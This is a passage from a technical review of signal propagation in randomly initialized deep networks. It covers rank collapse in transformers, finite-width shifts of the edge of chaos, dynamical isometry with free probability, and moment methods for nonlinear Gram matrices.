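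They then trained BERT-style networks for one pass through TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 15% of the tokens hidden.

| Layers | β | α | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | trainable | trained |
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1 | rank collapse | failed |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | entropy collapse | failed |

The runs with β = 1.8 used only 12 layers to rule out rank collapse as the reason they failed. A popular software library's default settings give this network a β of about 0.02, so with those settings and an ordinary skip connection of strength 1, the network fails at 60 layers.

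All the predictions were correct, but they were fairly easy ones. The runs only narrowed the boundary for α to between 1 and 1.5, and the boundary for β to between 0.02 and 1.8. Further one-layer networks, covering more values of β, showed the same contrast, in which attention could change in one group but stayed stuck on a few tokens in the other. Simulations of untrained networks gave more detailed support, since the measured similarity between tokens closely followed the predicted curve from layer to layer.

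The theory also fits BERT better than it fits language models that generate text. In those models, each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the first few average over very few tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore expect collapse to appear only among later tokens.

### How fast the tokens cluster

In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) proved that layers with unrelated random weights need not undo one another's effects, so rank collapse can occur even when no weights are repeated. They studied networks of attention layers with new random weights for every layer and every attention head (a separate copy of the attention mechanism within a layer), and treated depth as time. As the change made by each layer gets smaller and the number of layers grows, the tokens behave like particles pushed around a sphere by random forces.

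The tokens cluster because the forces are shared. When attention is nearly uniform, each layer gives every token the same random push, and enough shared pushes line the tokens up. In high dimensions, the average inner product u between tokens then follows

du/dt = u(1 − u),

the logistic equation familiar from population growth. Starting from u = 0.01, it reaches 0.5 at time 4.6 and 0.99 at time 9.2. If η is the size of a layer's contribution relative to the skip connection and H is the number of heads, each layer advances time by about η²/H. With η = 0.1 and one head, the tokens would need some 460 layers to get halfway. Giorlandino and Goldt's update rule reduces to the same equation when the skip connection is strong, which is good evidence for both, since the two groups used quite different methods.

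Koubbi and colleagues also found regimes in which clustering is very slow, most clearly when attention is sharp and different tokens attend to different others. But making attention sharp has a drawback, since Giorlandino and Goldt identify sharp random attention as entropy collapse. Koubbi and colleagues studied only the forward pass, not whether such networks train.

### What skip connections and normalization change

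*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) showed that in a tanh network with skip connections, the correlation between two inputs approaches its limit polynomially instead of exponentially. Such a network stays near the edge of chaos for many layers without careful tuning. Gradients can still explode, but usually more slowly than exponentially.

The ReLU is an exception. Suppose each block adds to its input the output of two random weight matrices with a ReLU between them, and this output has the same mean square as the input. The two are uncorrelated on average, so each block doubles the squared size of the signal, and 50 blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Dividing each block's contribution by √L, where L is the number of blocks, reduces the total growth to (1 + 1/L)^L, which never exceeds 2.72. The right initial scale therefore depends on the depth, and Yang and Schoenholz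 concluded that neither Xavier nor He initialization can be optimal for networks with skip connections. In their MNIST experiments, the theory predicted which initial variances would perform best after training. Performance depended on how much the gradients exploded in tanh networks, and on how far apart the network pushed two inputs in ReLU networks. Their networks had no convolutions or normalization.

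Normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, has a large effect that depends on where it is applied. The original transformer used Post-Norm, which rescales the sum of the skip connection and the block's output. Most current models use Pre-Norm, which rescales only the copy of the signal that enters the block, not the running sum. Under Pre-Norm, the sum grows roughly as the square root of the depth, while each block's contribution stays about the same size, so later blocks change the signal less relative to its size. Under Post-Norm, every block has the same relative influence, and the losses continue at the same rate through the full depth of the network.

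*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) tested this in networks of feedforward blocks without attention, measuring the effective number of directions in which a change to the input can still affect the output. With Pre-Norm, this number before training stayed above 20% of the width at every depth and weight scale tried, and all of those networks learned CIFAR-10. With Post-Norm, it fell to 1–2% in the deepest networks with the largest weights, and their accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain this, because Everett searched over learning rates for each network. Pre-Norm also has a drawback, since a block that barely changes the signal loses little information but also computes little. In trained Pre-Norm language models, removing a single deep layer often does hardly any harm.

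The pattern is the same with attention. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied language models in which each token attends only to earlier ones. At initialization, attention in these models amounts to averaging over all the tokens so far. The attention layer's influence is constant with depth under Post-Norm but falls as one over the depth under Pre-Norm, so tokens become similar more slowly under Pre-Norm. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the uniform average from the attention weights, the growth in similarity largely stopped, which is direct evidence that averaging causes the growth.

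Normalizing the queries and keys limits how large the scores can get. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes this as preventing entropy collapse.

### Starting to learn and learning well

All these experiments test whether a network starts to train, which the theory has predicted well. It predicts much less about what a network learns once training starts. The trainable networks in the 2016 experiments all reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but they scored 98% on new images from MNIST and only 55% on new images from CIFAR-10. q, χ₁ and ξ cannot explain the difference because none of them depends on the labels.

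Two initializations can also pass the signal equally well but lead to different kinds of learning. Dividing each block's contribution by √L keeps signals under control. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this with dividing by L in transformers of up to 128 layers. They had to analyse how the weights change during training to find that layers can remain in lazy training under the √L rule. Dividing by L avoided this in every layer, and it was the only rule they tried that let them tune the learning rate on a two-layer model and reuse it on deep ones. Compared with a standard method that adjusts for width but not depth, it saved about 12% of the computation for models of the best shape with 1.9 billion parameters, and 34% for very deep ones.

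A prediction made at initialization can fail as soon as training starts. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish throughout the region that the diagram marks as trainable, yet networks in that region do train. Skip connections carry gradients to the token vectors from the first step, which changes the vectors and breaks the symmetrical arrangement of tokens that the prediction depends on.

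Training can also make a bad start worse. In the 48-layer Post-Norm models that Wang and colleagues trained on web text, random initial weights explain why the token vectors start out so similar, but not why training fails to separate them. During training, the vectors entering each normalization step grow, and the normalization divides the gradient by their size, so the layers that would have to change receive almost no gradient. The models' loss stalled near that of a model that ignores the preceding text and predicts every token at its overall frequency.

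## How far do networks of finite width depart from the theory?

Mean-field theory replaces averages over a layer's neurons with their expected values. In a layer of n neurons, the actual average differs from the expected value by a random relative error, typically of order 1/√n. One such error has little effect, but each layer introduces another, and the errors compound.

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives a milder version of the earlier example, which used factors of 1.5 and 0.5. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The mean squared distance over many networks stays constant, but 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so most networks lose about 1% of the squared distance every two layers. A typical network has 37% of it left after 200 layers and less than 1% after 1,000.

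Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and shows how fast the product shrinks in a typical network. The average of ln 1.1 and ln 0.9 is about −0.005, which is minus half the variance of the factor (0.01). More generally, if a factor is 1 + ε, where ε is small and averages zero, then ln(1 + ε) averages about −Var(ε)/2. In a layer of n neurons, this variance is c/n for some constant c. After d layers, the typical logarithm has therefore fallen by about cd/(2n), which depends on the network's size only through depth divided by width.

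### Depth divided by width

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a precise version of this for ReLU networks with He initialization. Take a small change to the input and follow its squared size to the output, rescaled so that its mean is 1. The logarithm of the result is approximately Gaussian, with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

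β = 5 · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_d)

and nᵢ is the width of layer i. (A small extra term depends on the shape of the weight distribution, but only in the first layer.) The 5 comes from a single neuron. Its contribution to the squared size is 2g² half the time and 0 otherwise, where g is a standard Gaussian number. This has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5.

If a network has d layers, all of width n, β is 5d/n. With 20 layers of width 100, β is 1, so the typical squared size is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and roughly two thirds of networks fall between 0.22 and 1.65. A network ten times as deep must be ten times as wide to stay equally close to the infinite-width theory, so 200 layers of width 1,000 give the same figures. With 200 layers of width 100, β is 10 and the typical value is below 0.01, although the mean is still 1.

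The limit also depends on whether width or depth goes to infinity first. At fixed depth, β goes to zero as the width grows, and every network matches the average. At fixed width, the typical signal vanishes as the depth grows. Hanin and Nica let width and depth grow together, which keeps β finite.

The ReLU is convenient because the pattern of active neurons can be replaced with independent coin flips. The pattern depends on the weights, but Hanin and Nica proved that this replacement doesn't change the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values if the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero. With tanh, the slopes depend on the size of the signal, which also fluctuates.

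### Does the edge of chaos move?

For tanh networks, researchers disagreed about whether finite width shifts the edge of chaos. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) simulated random networks with a bias variance of 0.09 and measured how fast a tiny difference between two signals grows per layer. In the narrowest networks, the difference shrank at every weight variance they tried. In wider networks, it began to grow at a weight variance that was close to the mean-field value when the width was large.

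They also started from two perpendicular inputs at the mean-field edge and averaged over 10,000 runs. The signals became similar faster than the theory predicts, as if each layer removed an extra fraction μ/n of the remaining difference. They found μ ≈ 0.66 by fitting, not by deriving it, and suggested that a network's width should be at least μ times its depth for the infinite-width theory to apply.

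Two calculations found no shift in the critical point. *The edge of chaos* used methods from quantum field theory to expand in powers of depth over width. Finite width changed how far correlations persist through the layers but did not seem to move the critical point. The paper adds that this conclusion "should however be regarded with skepticism", because the theory breaks down at the critical point itself. *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields* (Terin, 2025) used a different field theory and also found no shift at the order of approximation considered. Terin's simulated finite-width networks followed the mean-field threshold, though a shift of the size Caesar later calculated would be easy to miss in wide networks.

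### The distance as a random walk

Caesar treated the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs as a random walk, with one step per layer. Its average step, or drift, is

ln χ₁ + a₁/n,

where χ₁ is the mean-field growth factor from the previous section and a₁ is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the signal size. Most of a₁ comes from the rule for ln(1 + ε). The rest comes from fluctuations in the signal size and from chance alignment between the signal and the difference. For the ReLU, a₁ is −5/2, in agreement with Hanin and Nica. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, it is −1.68.

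At the mean-field edge, ln χ₁ is zero, so only the negative term remains. A typical tanh network of width 64 then shrinks squared distances by about 2.6% per layer, or 14-fold over 100 layers. Stopping this requires larger weights, so that χ₁ is slightly above 1. The edge value of C, the weight variance times the width n, rises by about 7.9/n, from 1.76 to 1.88 at width 64. The shift is this large because larger weights also push tanh further into its flat regions, so χ₁ rises slowly with C.

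The simulations that tested this sampled each layer's signals directly, without generating weight matrices, because the signals are exactly Gaussian given those of the previous layer. At widths of 64 and 256, the measured drift was within 2% of the formula over a wide range of signal sizes. The measured shift agreed with 7.9/n within the statistical error at widths of 256 and above, but at width 64 it was 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.12.

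Orthogonal weight matrices provided a further test. They preserve the length of every vector, which removes most of the fluctuations without moving the mean-field edge. The shift should therefore be much smaller, and it was, by a factor of about four. The measured values were still 13 to 18% below the theory for orthogonal weights, and Caesar could not explain this gap.

Gradients follow the same walk as differences. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so a randomly oriented gradient travelling down has the same distribution of growth factors as a randomly oriented difference travelling up. This argument is exact at any width and does not need the false assumption that the backward pass uses fresh weights. For tanh at width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output at the mean-field edge, and 0.83 times at the corrected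 edge. Gradients of a real classification loss on MNIST images gave nearly the same figures.

### Why the calculations and simulations disagreed

The average over networks and the typical network have different critical points. If the logarithm of a quantity is Gaussian, the mean of the quantity exceeds its median, and the gap grows with the variance. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, the variance of the log distance grows by about 4/n per layer. Adding half of that to the drift of −1.68/n gives a growth rate of about +0.3/n for the mean distance, so the mean grows at the mean-field edge while the typical distance shrinks. Slightly smaller weights would keep the mean distance constant, but the typical distance stays constant only with larger ones. Gradients also differed in this way at the mean-field edge, where their median had fallen to 0.08 but their mean was 1.6.

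The two field-theory calculations average over networks, so they could not have found the typical network's shift. They also expand in depth over width, d/n, which hides a shift of either kind. If the critical point moves by an amount of order 1/n, the signal changes by a factor e^(kd/n) for some constant k. To first order this is 1 + kd/n, which looks like a small correction to the signal's size. The growth is clearly exponential only when the depth is comparable to the width. Caesar did not extend either calculation to higher orders, but this account fits both their results and the warning in *The edge of chaos*.

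The result of Tamai and colleagues needs a separate explanation, because they averaged over networks and still found extra decay. Their inputs started far apart, where the nonlinearity shrinks the difference between them by an amount proportional to its square. Fluctuations raise the average of that square and so increase the average decay. Their μ and Caesar's a₁ therefore measure different things.

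The typical value is usually the one that matters to someone training a single network, but even within one network the growth rate varies between inputs. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 networks, 64 neurons wide and 200 layers deep, at the mean-field edge. The distance shrank for 93% of the pairs. About 40% of the variance in the final log-distance came from differences between networks, and the rest from differences between pairs in the same network.

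### Does the correction help training?

The edge of chaos is a line of weight and bias variances, and each point on it has its own steady signal size. Larger signals make a tanh network more nonlinear, but they also shrink the differences in similarity between pairs of inputs, until all pairs are about equally similar. Caesar estimated how much information about the original similarity survives. This amount stayed constant along the line until the range of similarities had shrunk by a factor of about e. It depended on the ratio of width to depth, and 40-layer networks transmitted about 0.8 bits per pair at width 64 and 2.0 bits at width 512.

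The resulting initialization rule, Crinit, uses the largest signal that stays within this limit, corrects the weight variance for finite width, and shrinks the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at its steady size. Caesar trained tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, without normalization or skip connections, and averaged the test accuracy over 100 networks for each setting.

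| Initialization | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1, no biases | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| mean-field edge, with Crinit's signal size and first layer | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |

Crinit and the mean-field edge both did far better than the usual C = 1 in deep networks. The difference between the last two rows is within the statistical error at both depths. A larger comparison at 32 layers, with 1,000 networks of each kind, again found no difference in accuracy, though Crinit reached 85% training accuracy in about 4% fewer steps. Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of signal size and the first layer.

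In the tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the standard rules had a better chance because their learning rates and weight variances were tuned. Crinit at its default settings was more accurate in eight of twelve comparisons and tied in the other four. With the standard first layer instead of its own, it was more accurate in two, tied in nine and less accurate in one. Training steps change Crinit's smaller first-layer weights more relative to their size, which seems to explain much of the advantage.

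The search for the best weight variance without biases found C = 1.41 at 32 layers and 1.19 at 96. Caesar points out that these values lie on either side of 1.31, the corrected edge for zero bias, rather than around the mean-field value of 1. This only weakly supports the correction, because the mean-field edge at Crinit's chosen signal sizes has C = 1.47 and 1.24, which are just as close to the search results.

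The critical point may not be the best target for initialization. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) compared networks trained from different initializations and found that maximal susceptibility, roughly the point where activity responds most strongly to small changes, predicted learning more reliably than closeness to the critical point.

### Where the expansion fails

The formula a₁/n is the first term of an expansion in 1/n. It assumes that the signal size settles within far fewer than n layers, but small tanh signals settle slowly. At width 16, with a steady mean square of 0.02, the formula gives a₁ = −1.02, while the simulated drift corresponds to −0.64.

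It also fails near the end of the line where the biases vanish. There χ₁ barely changes with C at first, so offsetting the same drift takes a much larger shift, of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. The edge moves from 1 to about 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256.

When a tanh network is much deeper than it is wide, no choice of variances works well. At width 32 and 96 layers, Crinit reached 66% accuracy on MNIST and the mean-field edge reached 68%. The corrected edge requires signals so large that they compress the inputs too much. At the mean-field edge, the typical squared distance shrinks about 37-fold.

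Other architectures need their own calculations. Skip connections and normalization change the layer-by-layer factors. In convolutional networks, each neuron receives input only from nearby ones. Simulations by Tamai and colleagues suggest that in these networks, the depth may have to be compared with a power of the width instead of the width itself.

### What a limit theorem leaves open

Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomly initialized autoencoders*, proved a form of the edge of chaos for ReLU networks. If the width goes to infinity first and then the depth, the largest singular value of the Jacobian grows exponentially with depth when C is above 2 and shrinks exponentially when C is below 2. But even when C is exactly 2, 96 layers of width 64 give β = 7.5 in Hanin and Nica's formula, so the typical squared gradient falls to about 2% of its starting value. This is consistent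 with the theorem, which takes the width to infinity before the depth.

A theorem about finite networks can also leave open how wide a network must be. Berlyand and colleagues also bounded how much a ReLU network without biases can amplify any of its inputs. The bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the width grows, but the rate contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem does not show whether a width of 64 is enough. The error term in Hanin and Nica's theorem has an unspecified constant as well. Caesar needed simulations to find that the tanh formula is accurate to 2% at width 64 and can be badly wrong at width 16.

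## What do the Jacobian's singular values say about training speed?

At the edge of chaos, gradients keep their average squared size from layer to layer, but this can be true even when almost every direction vanishes. Suppose a Jacobian has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to zero. Their mean square is exactly 1, so a random error signal keeps its expected squared length when backpropagated. But the result is always a multiple of the same vector, so the early layers receive no information about the other 99 directions.

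A less extreme spread of singular values slows training because gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction. With a squared-error loss, the curvature along a direction grows with the square of its singular value, and the most curved direction limits the learning rate. If the singular values range from 0.1 to 10, then at a learning rate that is safe for the largest, gradient descent corrects errors 10,000 times more slowly along the direction with the smallest singular value than along the direction with the largest.

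In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) proposed a stronger condition called dynamical isometry, in which as many singular values as possible lie in a small range around a constant. Later papers usually define it as all singular values lying near 1. The Jacobian then acts almost like a rotation and nearly preserves the length of every error signal and the angles between them.

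### Free probability for products of layers

For L layers, the Jacobian's product of weight matrices W and slope matrices D reads

J = D_L W_L … D₂W₂D₁W₁,

and its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. Their density depends on more than the densities of the separate factors, because it also matters how the factors line up. Take two matrices that each double one direction and halve another. If they double the same direction, the product stretches by 4 and 1/4. If they double opposite ones, it stretches by 1 and 1.

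Free probability, a theory that the mathematician Dan Voiculescu invented, covers matrices whose eigenvectors have no systematic alignment. Mathematicians call such matrices free, and the density of their product follows from the densities of the factors. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, applied the theory to J as follows:

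1. For one factor, such as D², average 1/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues λ. This gives a function G(z) that encodes the whole density.
2. Compute M(z) = zG(z) − 1. Expanded in powers of 1/z, its coefficients are the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on.
3. Find the inverse function M⁻¹ and form the S-transform, S(y) = (1 + y) / (y · M⁻¹(y)).
4. Multiply the S-transforms of all the factors, WWᵀ and D² for every layer. If the factors are free, the result is the S-transform of JJᵀ.
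5. Reverse the first three steps to recover the density.

With the ReLU, for example, a share p of the neurons have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, so M(z) = p/(z − 1), M⁻¹(y) = 1 + p/y and S(y) = (1 + y)/(p + y). Gaussian weights of variance C/n have S(y) = 1/(C(1 + y)). Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all lengths and angles, have S(y) = 1. Multiplying them by √C changes this to S(y) = 1/C.

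At the edge of chaos, where the mean squared singular value is 1, the answer for the variance is simple, because the contributions of the factors add up. Each Gaussian weight matrix adds 1, each orthogonal one adds nothing, and each set of slopes adds (1 − p)/p. After L layers, the variance of the squared singular values is therefore:

| Activation | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
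| none (linear network) | L | 0 |
| ReLU (p = 1/2) | 2L | L |
| slopes of 0 or 1, share p with slope 1 | L/p | L(1 − p)/p |

The calculation assumes asymptotic freeness, meaning that the weight matrices and slope matrices become free as the width goes to infinity. This needs proof because the slopes in a layer depend on that layer's weights. Collins and Hayase (2021), in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*, proved it for orthogonal weights, after others had treated the Gaussian case. Their proof uses rotations that leave a layer's activation vector fixed. Applying such a rotation before the weight matrix changes the weights but not the slopes. The slopes therefore constrain the weights along only one of n directions, and the effect of this constraint vanishes as the width n grows. Freeness is also a weaker assumption than the false assumption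 that the backward pass uses fresh weights.

### Linear networks

In a linear network, J is just a product of weight matrices. If they are orthogonal, so is the product, and every singular value is exactly 1 at any depth. With Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, the largest squared singular value is (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L, or about 2.72L for a deep network. The largest singular value is thus 2 for one layer and 16.5 for 100 layers, while most of the others are nearly zero by then. (The text of Pennington and colleagues describes the largest singular value as growing linearly with depth, but their formula gives linear growth for its square.)

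Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of different depths on MNIST, with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer. The number of training steps grew with depth when the initial weights were independent random values of the standard size, but not when they were orthogonal. The difference was modest at around six layers, a typical depth for large applications at the time.

Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved, for linear networks only, that the advantage of orthogonal weights lasts throughout training. The width needed for fast convergence does not depend on depth with orthogonal weights, but must grow almost in proportion to depth with Gaussian weights. In narrower Gaussian networks, the loss very probably stays near its value for an output of zero for a number of steps that grows exponentially with a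 power of the depth. Orthogonal networks converge quickly because the singular values of products of consecutive layers stay within about 10% of their starting value during training.

### Why the ReLU fails and tanh can succeed

Rescaling the signals does not help a ReLU network, because half the neurons have slope 0 at any scale. Even with orthogonal weights, the Jacobian of a 200-layer ReLU network at the edge of chaos has a largest singular value of about 23.

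Pennington and colleagues compared this with hard tanh, a piecewise-linear version of tanh that has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside. Smaller signals put more neurons in the middle range, so p can come as close to 1 as desired. If only one neuron in 200 is outside that range, the formula for orthogonal weights gives a largest singular value of about 1.65 at 200 layers. Gaussian weights can't achieve this, because the weights by themselves add L to the variance. Isometry therefore needs both orthogonal weights and small signals, but has the drawback that the network starts out as an almost linear function.

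Theorists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about infinite depth. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, found that for various activation functions, the Jacobian's singular values can stay concentrated around 1 as depth goes to infinity. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, proved that isometry is impossible at infinite depth for activations such as tanh, even with orthogonal weights.

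The results probably differ because the calculations hold different things fixed. Combette and colleagues kept the initialization at the end of the edge of chaos where the biases vanish, and let the depth grow. For tanh, the signal's mean square then falls roughly as 1/(2l) at layer l, which reduces the mean squared slope to about 1 − 1/l. The product of these factors over all L layers makes the mean squared singular value shrink in proportion to 1/L. The hard-tanh recipe avoids this by choosing smaller signals for deeper networks. A network of any given depth can therefore be close to isometric, but no single setting works for every depth. Orthogonal weights still help in the theory of Combette and colleagues because they remove the leading fluctuations at finite width.

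### The training-speed experiments

To test whether isometry speeds up training, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10. They used three settings at the edge of chaos: tanh with a weight variance of 1.05/width, tanh with 2/width, and ReLU with 2/width. They tested each with Gaussian and orthogonal weights, training for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,000 images and averaging the results over 30 networks. They repeated the experiments with four optimizers and searched for the best learning rate in each case.

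Orthogonal tanh networks with the smaller weight variance learned fastest, and ReLU networks were slower by several orders of magnitude. As the theory predicts, orthogonal weights made a large difference only in the setting with small signals, where the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered more than the choice of optimizer. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that isometry matters, because the orthogonal and Gaussian networks share the same activation function and average gradient, while the comparison with ReLU networks also changes the activation function. However, at this ratio of depth to width, orthogonal weights also reduce finite-width fluctuations, which may account for part of the gain.

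A second experiment measured how many steps orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach about 25% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/L, where L is the network's depth, and the number of steps grew as √L, so a network four times as deep needed about twice as many steps. Networks with smaller signals trained faster because they could be trained at higher learning rates.

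A year later, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained tanh convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers, without skip connections or normalization. Each convolution has weights for a small patch of positions. They initialized the weights at the centre of the patch as an orthogonal matrix and set the rest to zero. Networks with 1,250 and 10,000 layers learned in about the same number of passes through the data. In a separate test on MNIST with 4,000 layers, a network with orthogonal initialization reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps, while one with Gaussian initialization was still below 60% after 90,000.

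### Isometry with skip connections and normalization

Skip connections make isometry easier to achieve. If a block adds β times its branch's output to its input, the block's Jacobian is I + βJₗ, where Jₗ is the branch's Jacobian. The singular values of the identity matrix I are all 1, so a small enough β brings the product of all the blocks' Jacobians close to isometry. Tarnowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that this works with any activation function, including the ReLU.

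Everett found that β = 1/√L keeps the effective number of directions in the initial Jacobian the same at every depth. But a small β also means that most of the gradient passes through only a few branches, so the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one. Many leading language models keep β at 1. Isometry is evidently not necessary for training, since Everett's Pre-Norm networks learned even when they had lost most of their directions. Losing directions did affect speed, however, as the highest stable learning rate began to fall at depths where final accuracy was still unharmed.

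Under Post-Norm, directions disappear just as fast when the derivative of normalization doesn't remove any. Everett found this by changing the derivative, which normally removes one direction each time, while leaving the forward pass alone. The design of the feedforward block matters more. Transformers typically expand the width fourfold before the activation function, and the ReLU then switches off about half of the expanded neurons. An expansion of at least twofold leaves enough active neurons to span the original space.

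Orthogonal matrices have returned in newer designs with several parallel skip connections, where a small matrix mixes the streams at every layer. A matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1 can keep the signal from exploding, but it averages the streams, so they can become identical after many layers. Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026), in *JPmHC*, replaced it with an orthogonal matrix and extended free probability to predict the resulting spectra. Their theory predicted that averaging would collapse the streams in a small puzzle-solving model that reuses its layers many times, but not in a 12-layer language model. The orthogonal version scored 4 to 7 points higher on the puzzles, though with only one run of each version. It did no better in language modelling, with three runs of each.

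### Did faster training give better accuracy?

In experiments by Pennington and colleagues, training speed and test accuracy were correlated up to a point. Both peaked at a small but nonzero signal size, whereas perfect isometry requires the signal size to approach zero. Networks that started near perfect isometry lost it sooner during training than those that started slightly further away.

Xiao and colleagues found a clearer separation between training and test performance. Their 10,000-layer network reached 82% on CIFAR-10, but a 50-layer network that processed the images at full resolution reached 89.9%. They concluded that test accuracy stops improving after tens or hundreds of layers. Networks with orthogonal convolutions that spread the weights over the whole patch fitted the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers. They attributed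 this to the loss of spatial detail, which orthogonal initialization does not prevent.

Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025), in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, compared exact with partial isometry in ReLU networks of width 64 on MNIST. Their exactly isometric block computes x − 2Bᵀ ReLU(Bx), where B is orthogonal. In the coordinates that B defines, this turns each number u into −|u|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere. Their partially isometric block has no skip connection and computes Qᵀ ReLU(Qx), with the same orthogonal Q in every layer. It preserves lengths along the directions of the active neurons and discards the rest. Test accuracies were:

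| Initialization | 5 layers | 50 layers | 200 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| partial isometry, no skip connections | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| exact isometry, with skip connections | 97.0% | 96.2% | 83.6% |
| separate orthogonal matrices, no skip connections | 96.4% | 91.5% | 11.4% |
| separate orthogonal matrices, with skip connections | 97.0% | 77.0% | 11.3% |

The failures in the last two rows are weak evidence about isometry, because the average squared gradient also changed from block to block. At the start of training, each block halved it without skip connections and multiplied it by 1.5 with them. The success in the first row also has a simple explanation. Applying the ReLU twice in the same coordinates gives the same result as applying it once, so the 200 layers initially compute the same function as a single layer, and a shallow network is enough for MNIST.

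## How are eigenvalues computed when the network is nonlinear?

Free probability can handle the Jacobian because the activation function enters it only as a diagonal matrix of slopes. The activations themselves are harder. For one layer without biases, they form the matrix

Y = f(WX),

where W holds the weights of n₁ neurons, X holds m data points with n₀ coordinates each, and the activation function f acts on every entry separately. The goal is to find the eigenvalues of M = YYᵀ/m, the Gram matrix across neurons. If the entries of Y were independent, the Marchenko–Pastur law would give the answer. If f were linear, known formulas for products of random matrices would give it. A nonlinear f rules out both, because the entries of Y still depend on one another and no general rule connects the singular values of f(Z) with those of Z.

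The dependence between entries of Z = WX is weak, but it changes the spectrum. If the weights have variance 1/n₀ and the data have variance 1, the entries of Z have variance 1 and any two of them are uncorrelated. However, two neurons and two data points select four entries that form the corners of a rectangle in Z. The product of these four entries averages 1/n₀ instead of zero, because each neuron applies the same weights to both data points. At n₀ = 1,000 this average is only 0.001, but the effect on the spectrum adds up because a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix contains about 250 billion such rectangles.

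### The moment method

Pennington and Worah used the moment method, which reconstructs the density of the eigenvalues λ from the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on. These averages are the coefficients of G(z), the average of 1/(z − λ) from the previous section:

G(z) = 1/z + ⟨λ⟩/z² + ⟨λ²⟩/z³ + …

The matrix (zI − M)⁻¹ is the resolvent of M, and G(z) is its trace divided by n₁.

The average of λᵏ is the trace of Mᵏ divided by n₁. Multiplying out Mᵏ turns this trace into a sum of products of 2k entries of Y. For k = 2, each product has the form

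Y(i,a) · Y(j,a) · Y(j,b) · Y(i,b),

where i and j are neurons and a and b are data points. It traces a closed walk from i to a to j to b and back to i. Its average depends on which indices coincide:

- If i ≠ j and a ≠ b, the walk goes round a rectangle, and the product averages about ζ²/n₀.
- If i = j or a = b, but not both, the walk crosses each of two edges twice. The product consists of two squared entries and averages about η².
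- If both pairs coincide, the product is the fourth power of a single entry. These terms are too rare to matter in the limit.

The two constants are

η = E[f(g)²] and ζ = (E[f′(g)])²,

where g is a standard Gaussian number. Adding up the terms gives a mean eigenvalue of η and a variance of

η² · n₁/m + ζ² · n₁/n₀.

The η² term is the Marchenko–Pastur variance for independent entries, and the ζ² term comes from the rectangles.

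For longer walks, only some patterns of coinciding indices contribute in the limit. A walk can be drawn as a polygon with 2k corners, where corners with the same index are glued together. If no two gluings cross, the result is a tree of loops that touch at single corners. A loop of two edges contributes η, and a longer loop of 2j edges contributes ζʲ/n₀ʲ⁻¹. Crossing patterns are more numerous, but each is smaller by at least a factor of n₀, so they drop out in the limit. The limiting density therefore depends on f only through η and ζ.

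Pennington and Worah added up all the trees by sorting them according to the length of the loop that contains the starting corner. When n₀, n₁ and m are equal, this gives

zG = 1 + ηzG² + (ζzG²)² + (ζzG²)³ + …

with one term for each loop length. Summing the series and multiplying out leaves a quartic equation for G:

ζ(η − ζ)z²G⁴ − ζz²G³ − (η − ζ)zG² + zG − 1 = 0.

The eigenvalue density at λ is −1/π times the imaginary part of G(λ + iε) as ε falls to 0. For other ratios of n₀, n₁ and m, the equation is longer but still quartic.

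### Three activation functions

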